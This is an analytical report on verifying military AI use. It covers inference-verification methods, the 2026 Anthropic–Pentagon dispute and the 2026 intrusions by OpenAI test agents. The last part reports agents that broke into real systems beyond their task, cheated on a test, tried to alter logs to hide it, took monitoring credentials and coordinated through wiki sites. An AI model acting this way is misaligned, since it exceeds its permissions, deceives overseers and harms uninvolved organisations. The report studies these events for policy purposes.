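Suppose the inspectors' computer gives "truck" a total of 7.31 and "tank" 7.30, and the recorded answer has "tank". The divergence is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the recorded answer instead has "ambulance", with a total of 4.10, the divergence is 3.21. Rounding is a poor explanation for a divergence that large, so the inspectors would want to know whether another model wrote the answer or somebody edited it.

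To set the tolerance, the inspectors first run the approved model on hardware they trust and record the divergences. They average these over batches of many tokens. If they accept a false alarm in 1% of batches from the approved model, they set the tolerance so that 99% of these averages fall below it.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a 300-token answer generated as claimed would have about six mismatches at most. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a cheaper copy with its weights rounded to four bits within 300 tokens. It also detected simulated software faults and the use of wrong seeds.

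When the inspectors accepted honest runs from two types of chip, the normal range widened, and a small change in one model's temperature setting became hard to detect. A state that insisted on a generous tolerance for its varied military hardware would likewise find it easier to deviate without being detected.

Another version of the method compares compressed samples of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect a copy of the model reduced to four-bit precision. However, these samples show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. This is a serious gap for a rule about who or what made a decision. Cryptographic proofs would avoid both problems, but one system took about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

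### How often the checks go wrong

Research in 2026 has made exact reruns look more practical. Engineers can force a model to round in the same way every time, but at first this reduced the computer's output by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), and later work cut the loss to about 34%. A military would still be reluctant to give up a third of its computing capacity in a war.

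Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the operator may not have to slow down inference. If inspectors have the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain operations, they can reproduce the run's rounding errors exactly, even on a different NVIDIA chip. The errors are therefore evidence of which software and hardware the operator used. The operator would have to keep more detailed records, presumably including which requests the chip processed together.

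Checks are much less reliable when inspectors see only a model's answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tested whether a provider had swapped the model it advertises for a smaller one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its method caught an average of 92.5% of swaps within one family of models, but only 69% for the hardest pair. If one case in 1,000 were a real swap, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a false-alarm rate of about 5% and found that its method's ability to detect a less precise copy of a model depended on the model and the test questions.

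A correct alarm can result from an accidental fault as well as from cheating. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its models answer English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. They also mention outside companies serving the Kimi K2 model, some of which reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on one rough measure. Inspectors who reran the workloads would have flagged such faults whether or not anyone meant to cheat. They could learn more from later checks, because an operator with a software fault can repair it and pass the following month.

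### Checks on training and checks on use

Many of the proposals address who may train a powerful model, and far fewer address what a military may do with one. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods for detecting two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Five count as national technical means because they need little or no help from the suspected state:

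- satellite images, including infrared ones that pick up heat,
- electricity use,
- customs records,
- financial records, and
- whistleblowers.

Another three methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their location or how their owner uses them. Satellite images can show a hot building with large cooling units, but not which model is running inside.

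In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rely more on inspections, which they think can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most technical methods need years of development. One technical measure they favour is a limit on how fast data can enter and leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer text requests but could not usefully join a large training run. A military data centre with such a limit would comply with a ban on training but could still be used to rank targets.

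Scher and Thiergart also explain that deployment is harder to monitor because inspectors would need to know about every copy of the model, and one they missed could be used for forbidden work anywhere. They suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre with very strong security.

A third approach is to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses placing a secure processor with each AI chip in a protective enclosure, to record or restrict what the chip does. Two rival blocs could each supply one processor per device, and the device would shut down if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, a state that slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production would have a 63% chance of being caught by these inspections.

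| Proposal | Training | Deployment | What the monitored state has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Main purpose | Not a target | Little or nothing for five methods; visits or special chips for the other five |
| Scher and Thiergart | Main purpose | Considered difficult | Inspectors and cameras first, special chips later |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, on a large scale | Varies by layer |
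| Aarne and Petrie | Main purpose | Discussed, including for weapons | A secure processor with every relevant chip |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Indirectly | Main purpose | Taps on every outside cable, and stored records |

Researchers have also made progress on repeating training exactly. The software in *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested, bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a complete training run that outsiders can repeat and check step by step, though making the run repeatable slows the core calculations several times over.

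Fine-tuning matters for military use because it lets a ministry cheaply change how a commercial model behaves. An exact replay of the fine-tuning could show that the ministry used only the examples it declared. Behavioural tests would still be needed to determine whether those examples made the model more likely to escalate.

### What a passed check says about a strike

Suppose a ministry's data centre passes every check for a month. Inspectors can be fairly confident that the approved model wrote nearly all the recorded answers. If the sensors worked, inspectors can also roughly estimate how much other computing could have taken place. One recorded answer identifies a column of vehicles and gives its coordinates. It may have gone to a missile battery, a supply officer looking for a clear road or a class of trainees. Rerunning the model would give the same coordinates in each case, so it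 would not show which of them received the answer.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about malicious use, which they say depends mostly on what people do with a computation's result. A request to find weaknesses in a computer network looks the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker, and neither the model nor a processor attached to the chip can reliably distinguish the two. To verify a promise of human control, inspectors would need evidence from outside the data centre.

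Sending human approvals through the same monitored cables could provide some of this evidence. An officer would sign each approval with a digital key, and the software would release a target to a weapon only after receiving the signature. The taps would hash both messages, so inspectors could later confirm that the approval came first and how many seconds passed between the proposal and the signature. They still wouldn't know whether the officer had thought about the target. The record would also miss an order that someone gave by radio after reading the coordinates off a screen.

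The larger problem is that a bombing campaign may need little computing. If a model wrote 100,000 tokens about each of the 13,000 targets of the first month of the Iran war, it would write 1.3 billion in all. One server producing 5,000 tokens a second would finish in about three days. Both rates are illustrative, but even if the true workload were 100 times larger, ten such servers could handle it in a month. The RAND plan is designed for thousands of chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

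This is also a difficulty for a proposal by Fujimoto and Benz to limit and monitor computing specifically for military AI. They suggest that the amount of computing may track danger more closely in military systems than in others, and call for research to find out. That may be true of training, since a more capable model usually takes more computing to make. But once the model exists, a thousand requests about an enemy's missile bases take no more computing than a thousand requests about spare parts.

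Other military systems fall outside the sampling frame. A drone may carry its own chip and never contact a data centre. A ship or field headquarters may have a few servers in a locked room, which produce too little heat for a satellite to detect. A state might also run a secret site. Tracking chips from the factory could reveal a large secret site, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that owners of small numbers of chips might be exempt, and it would be hard to trace all the chips already sold.

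One possible way to cover small uses of a frontier model is to encrypt every copy of its weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. Even a single request would then leave a record. The encryption would have to start before anyone copied the weights elsewhere, and it can't work for models whose weights developers have already published. Armed forces would also resist it for equipment that has to work without a connection, because commanders wouldn't want a model to stop when a monitoring device failed.

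Aarne and Petrie suggest installing a secure processor in each drone so that a state could prove that its drones require a human in the loop, though they call the idea speculative. Engineers would first have to turn this requirement into a rule that a processor can check. The design would also have to prevent the owner from swapping in an unrestricted processor when war broke out, and let foreign inspectors confirm this without learning too much about the rest of the drone. If the processor only recorded the drone's behaviour, the owner could abandon the arrangement at any time, and its rival's main remedy would be to abandon it too.

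### Military secrets and the inspector

To rerun a targeting request, the computers need the model's weights and the original request, which might include a satellite image, an intercepted message or a report from a spy. Inspectors would therefore be asking for some of a government's most closely held information, and critics of arms control have long objected that openness exposes weaknesses to an enemy.

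The main way to protect the secrets is to have computers process them and give the inspectors almost no information. In the trusted facility that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator's guards control the outer room, block radio signals, search people on their way out and make sure that only the agreed result leaves. If each of 3,200 checks produced a single yes or no, the inspectors would take away 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes.

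Even 400 bytes could reveal secrets if the inspectors could choose the questions. A program that reported whether a request mentions a certain submarine base would give away a secret in a single bit. The operator would therefore have to approve the test program in advance and stop inspectors from changing it. But if the operator knows what is being tested, it can more easily prepare records that pass. This is less of a problem for the check on which model ran, because both sides can know the method as long as the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will pick.

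A rival could also learn from the number of hashes that the headquarters had become busy, for example if the number tripled overnight. The operator could hide this by sending meaningless hashes at quiet times, but it would then need an agreed way to account for them. Other secrets, such as a target's location, may no longer matter after some months. Inspectors could wait until then to ask about a record, but they would discover any breach months late.

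Aarne and Petrie propose that military data centres could have no outside connection, with only short, verifiable statements of compliance leaving them. This would suit a laboratory that develops and tests models. But a system that guides operations has to exchange data with sensors and commanders all day, so its owner would have to allow the monitoring devices on working military networks.

An operator might also fear that a foreign monitoring device contained a hidden transmitter or a switch to disable the data centre in a crisis, and an inspector might fear that the operator had tampered with the device. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of such tampering by a highly capable adversary. Their optical splitters reduce the number of components that both sides must trust, but both would still have to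 trust the source of the powerful chips in the facility that reruns the work.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Fujimoto and Benz note that states have failed for decades to agree on a formal system for verifying it. They attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the many legitimate uses of the techniques. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, but their plans assume that leaders are strongly committed to cooperation. A government that won't promise human control in writing seems unlikely to let foreign engineers attach devices to its military networks.

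States could begin by sharing less sensitive information, such as the locations of their data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that these locations are less secret than what the data centres do, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors could then practise on commercial data centres, where a mistake would do less harm. Officials could learn how often honest operators fail a check, which they would need to know before making any accusation.

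Sealed records could also help a state clear itself of an accusation, even without inspections. Suppose a missile hits a rival's radar station, and the rival claims that software chose the target by itself. The accused government could open the records for that hour and let a trusted facility rerun them. The hashes would prove that nobody had edited the records since the strike, and the rerun could show that the approved model had recommended no attack. The disclosure would be voluntary and limited to one hour, and the government might accept it to avoid a war. But the rival could still suspect that another model had been running on an undeclared server.

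## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over limits on use

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These limits were norms of conduct for military AI that a private supplier had set for its own customer. Anthropic could not see what anyone asked Claude to do on the military's classified networks. This limited its ability to check compliance with these norms, even though a supplier that built the model and held a Top Secret clearance seems better placed to do so than a foreign inspector.

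### How the two sides fell out

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for the public. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

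That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

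Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security while the second implied it was essential.

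On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in law. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment behind it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

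### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order is the best indication of other suppliers' terms. Eight companies signed agreements in 2026 to put AI on classified networks. If officials followed the order, each contract contains the "any lawful use" clause. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none had raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto.

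OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on a bad day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views. He added that OpenAI itself later called the announcement of its deal confusing.

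A safety layer might be a filter that checks requests before they reach the model. It could restrain the military if the supplier controlled it and received its alerts. If the Pentagon could change the settings, the filter would mainly help officials who already wanted to follow the rules. A contract that allowed every lawful use could therefore still restrain the military through a filter the supplier controlled, while one with many prohibitions could leave nobody outside the Pentagon able to enforce them.

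### What would count as a departure

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. As an example of mass surveillance, he said that officials can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not say how many people the government would have to watch for surveillance to count as "mass".

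Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance, though they appeared to want the same limits. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If an office bought the location records of everyone in Chicago and had Claude look for suspicious patterns, Amodei would call this mass surveillance even if a court found it lawful. Parnell had described mass surveillance as illegal, so he could say that a lawful programme was something else, and under an "any lawful use" clause it would not be a departure.

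The disagreement over weapons was more about who could change the rule. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons without asking anyone outside the government, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a limit in a contract.

### What a supplier can see

A supplier can see the most about how its model is used when customers use its ordinary commercial service. Anthropic's safeguards on that service can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Amodei said the company had shut down cyberattacks in which attackers sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party tried to abuse Claude. The safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. The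 litigation did not reveal how long Anthropic keeps a government customer's requests or which of its employees can read them.

Anthropic has almost no way of its own to see how its models are used on a classified network that the government controls. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court it had no "kill switch".

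The Pentagon was accusing Anthropic of being able to sabotage operations, so the company had an obvious motive to deny it. But the Pentagon could examine its own networks and produced no evidence that Anthropic had this ability. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government has since abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

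It is unclear who reads the risk scores. If the Pentagon's inspector general could read them, they might help investigators find an illegal search that Anthropic would never hear about. It is also unclear what Anthropic's engineers see when they help military users. They respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, so an engineer who received a complaint that Claude keeps misreading drone footage would learn that the military uses Claude to interpret it.

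The military often uses Claude through the product of a contractor, which gets the model from Anthropic and connects it to maps, databases and other software. The contractor may know much more than Anthropic about what the product does. The companies running these platforms had also agreed to the usage policy, so they were partly responsible for upholding it. A contractor that noticed a breach would have to choose between telling Anthropic and protecting its business with the military. The public record does not show what these contractors log or whether they have to report breaches to Anthropic.

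A supplier that hands over the model's weights without conditions loses even these indirect sources. The customer can run the model on a computer with no outside connection and can probably remove many of its refusals with a little more training. The court record describes Anthropic as "providing the model" to the Pentagon or a contractor, but does not show whether either could copy or retrain the weights.

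Refusals that a supplier trains into a model work even when nobody monitors its use. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, it said that these models refuse less often when handling classified material (The Washington Times, 2025), which implies that they still refuse sometimes. But Anthropic would not learn of a request that Claude refused on a classified network, and the user could rephrase the request or divide the work into steps that look harmless.

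Two hypothetical breaches show how much detection depends on where the model runs. In the first, an office has Claude build profiles of a million Americans from purchased location data, which takes at least a million requests. In the second, a unit lets Claude choose targets for attack drones, which might take a few hundred requests that look like ordinary intelligence work.

| Where the model runs | Could the supplier notice the profiles? | Could it notice the drone attacks? |
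|---|---|---|
| The supplier's commercial service | Probably, from the number and content of the requests | Perhaps, if the model itself sends the order to fire |
| A classified government network | Only through a complaint, a support request or a leak | Only through a complaint, a support request or a leak |
| A contractor's product on such a network | Only if the contractor notices and passes it on | Only if the contractor passes it on, though it may well know how the model connects to the drones |
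| Weights held by the customer | Only through a leak | Only through a leak, or wreckage that someone else examines |

Even on the commercial service, the supplier might not recognise the drone attacks as a breach. When the model sends an order to fire, the order might go to an officer's screen for confirmation, and the supplier could not tell from the prompts whether an officer approved it. This would make Anthropic's limit on weapons harder to monitor than its other limit, even with full access to the prompts.

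### Did Anthropic know how the military used Claude?

Anthropic knew the broad categories of use, which Amodei listed in his February statement as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. These categories include most of what a headquarters does, so the company could not have learned from them which operations Claude was helping to plan.

The best-known reported military use of Claude was in the American operation in Caracas that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Claude's role in the operation is unclear.

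The court record contains an episode that may be related. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation, when speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. He did not name the executive, and Lin did not identify the operation or the software company in the order. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality, and no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February break that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic also disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any specific operation, according to Scientific American.

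Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later appeals ruling, mentions government evidence of a more serious objection, in which Anthropic said a "potential" operation would violate its terms of use. This may be a looser description of the executive's remark, but if it was a separate event, Anthropic knew about at least one operation before it happened. Either way, someone must have told the company something, because it could not have found out from prompts on a classified network.

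The war with Iran is a clearer test because officials have acknowledged using Claude in it. American forces were already striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products, and the six-month transition let the Pentagon keep using Claude. On 5 March Amodei wrote that the military should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and offered the models at nominal cost with continuing support from Anthropic's engineers. He therefore knew, like anyone who had followed the news, that Claude might be helping in a war. Neither his statements nor the court order indicates that Anthropic knew of any particular strike beforehand, though an employee with a security clearance could have known without being able to say so.

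### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The most concrete evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, this was a bad idea, because an officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects more generally to the "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

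A flat prohibition would create less uncertainty than a telephone call, because planners would know in advance which uses were barred and could buy another model for them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions apart from its usage policy. Amodei wrote that such decisions belong to the military, not to private companies, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

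Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Amodei mainly argued that current models are not reliable enough for use in weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. A manufacturer has good reason to refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. The models' inconsistent answers in the war experiments give his argument some support, though those experiments did not test weapons. Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

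Anthropic also had a technical worry about surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Amodei mainly argued that the law had not kept up with AI and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. That is a view about public policy, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should decide the matter. Still, refusing to sell for that reason does not set policy for the military as long as the military can buy from someone else, and Hegseth said it could.

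### Two courts, two answers

Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The first designation relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that the law was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a company arguing openly about contract terms. She permanently barred the agencies involved from enforcing the designation or carrying out Trump's order.

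Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent, Steptoe reports.

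At the hearing in May, majority judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had called the model "still unpredictable" and "a fundamental black box" respectively, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had told the court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Testing can't rule this out, because 3,000 tests would probably miss a refusal that occurs once in 100,000 requests. But this is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could help the government exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

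The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts. The Pentagon had set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

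### What a rival can learn

Foreign governments could learn from the dispute, without spying, that the Pentagon wants every AI contract to allow any lawful use, that Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, and that the company could not monitor its models on classified networks. The US government put its entire official record of the decision on the court's public docket.

The demand shows what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, but not whether it planned to do it. Officials may have rejected the limits because they wanted autonomous weapons soon, or because they did not want any company to set a precedent. A cautious rival would prepare for the first possibility, and Parnell's denial would do little to reassure it.

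A rival government also can't rely on a supplier to report violations. Even if Anthropic had seen every prompt, its employees could not have told a foreign government about a breach without revealing classified information. The company also had a lot to lose by angering Washington, since it estimated that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The limits were easy to withdraw. The Pentagon had worked under them for two years, then within months made them grounds for excluding the company.

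Suppliers could make such changes easier to notice by publishing their military terms and announcing every amendment. A rival state would then learn when a use became permitted, though not whether anyone had tried it. However, governments could forbid the announcements. The openness would probably also be one-sided, because a Chinese developer seems very unlikely to publicly sue the People's Liberation Army over how it uses a model. China can therefore learn more from disputes like this one than the United States can.

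## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the US–China incident channel

In June and July 2026, AI agents broke into systems belonging to the Australian government and the American company Hugging Face, apparently without orders. OpenAI was testing or training the agents, and no armed force was using them. The cases are still relevant to rules for military AI because they show how long it can take to learn that an agent has entered a network, whose agent it was and whether anyone sent it. In September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

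### When each party found out

Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data, announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI later published a technical report describing its agents' part in the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the Australian case, based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November.

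| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The victim noticed | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Other authorities heard | By 16 July (law enforcement) | 15 September (signals intelligence agency), 19 September (prime minister's office) |
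| The public heard | 16 July of the intrusion, 21 July of OpenAI's part | 24 September |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, which would shorten the delay by a month, but the timeline from the released documents puts it in June.

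Most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's engineers briefed officials on 22 September. An Australian inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies did not notice the intrusion.

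OpenAI was also slow to acknowledge that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It did so on 5 September, after Reuters reported that a swarm of agents had taken over a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Unnamed employees had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, then found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

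Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered three organisations and tests going back to April, so the public may have learned of some of these intrusions about three months after they happened.

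### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence

Hugging Face detected the agents with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. By 16 July, the company knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was responsible.

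OpenAI had received an alert about its agents on 27 June. The staff on duty traced the activity to a test of cyber skills and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 17 July, after reading of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's investigators to an outside account where the agents had stored files, and the next day the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

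Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each clue was weak alone, since stolen credentials can change hands and an attacker can hijack someone else's server. But the two companies had collected their records separately, and three matches would be hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI announced their involvement the next day.

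Some of the traces were misleading. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a correction that Hugging Face published on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up a testing tool that the agents misused, and had labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing security test. The tool had a feature that the original CyberGym lacks, so an investigator who trusted the label could have blamed the wrong people.

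### Accident or order

The match established whose agents they were, but not whether anyone had sent them. OpenAI held nearly all the evidence on that question: the tasks it had set, the agents' written reasoning and the messages they had sent each other. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions online, and had guessed that Hugging Face might have them. It published its full account on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began.

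Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That window excludes the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue, which a suspicious government would want to ask about first. METR also differed on the agents' motive, which it thought was mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Either motive is compatible with an accident, but the disagreement suggests that people may interpret an incident differently even when they have complete transcripts.

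A rival could also question the transcripts. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Outsiders must take that largely on trust, especially since the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios reported.

In another case, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in Willison (2026), a testing company called Irregular invented a target for a hacking exercise and gave it a name that happened to match a real web address. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not, so the model attacked the real site. Its operator would have seen an ordinary attack, because only the instructions for the exercise showed that it was a mistake, and the operator did not have them.

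A foreign government might accept that nobody ordered an intrusion and still hold the developer responsible. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and its staff let the test continue after a warning. Many governments would call that reckless. Even without recklessness, the intrusion would breach a rule like the one in the 1972 naval agreement, because most of that agreement's prohibitions do not depend on intent.

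### If the target had been a military network

Suppose the same agents had entered a Chinese naval supply network on 11 July. Five days later, Chinese analysts might have known roughly as much as Hugging Face did. They would have seen thousands of coordinated actions over a weekend and found the name of an American company's server in their logs. OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups. Without access to the agents' instructions, the analysts would probably have concluded that the United States had ordered the operation. Learning that the agents belonged to a private company would not have reassured them much, because OpenAI supplies the Pentagon.

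Matching the evidence would also have been much harder. Hugging Face answered OpenAI's questions within a day, partly because OpenAI was already a customer. A Chinese admiral would not tell an American company which of the navy's passwords were stolen. The two sides could instead compare hashes, short strings that each side would calculate from the stolen passwords. If the hashes matched, both would know they were investigating the same intrusion. Neither would learn a password it did not already have, provided the passwords were long and random. Someone would still have to propose the comparison, and in July 2026 there was no agreed channel for that.

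The delay could matter more than the quality of the evidence. It took nine days to identify the agents' owner and more than six weeks to get a detailed explanation. If the agents had disrupted a missile-warning network, Chinese leaders might have had to decide within minutes how to respond, with only their own log of the attack as evidence.

An intrusion like the Australian one raises a different problem because it caused no visible damage. The agent had created a small test file on the server. If navy technicians had found such a file in August, before anyone told them about the agent, they could reasonably have taken it for preparation for an attack. An explanation from Washington in September would then have looked like an excuse the Americans had made up after being caught.

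### What the two governments announced

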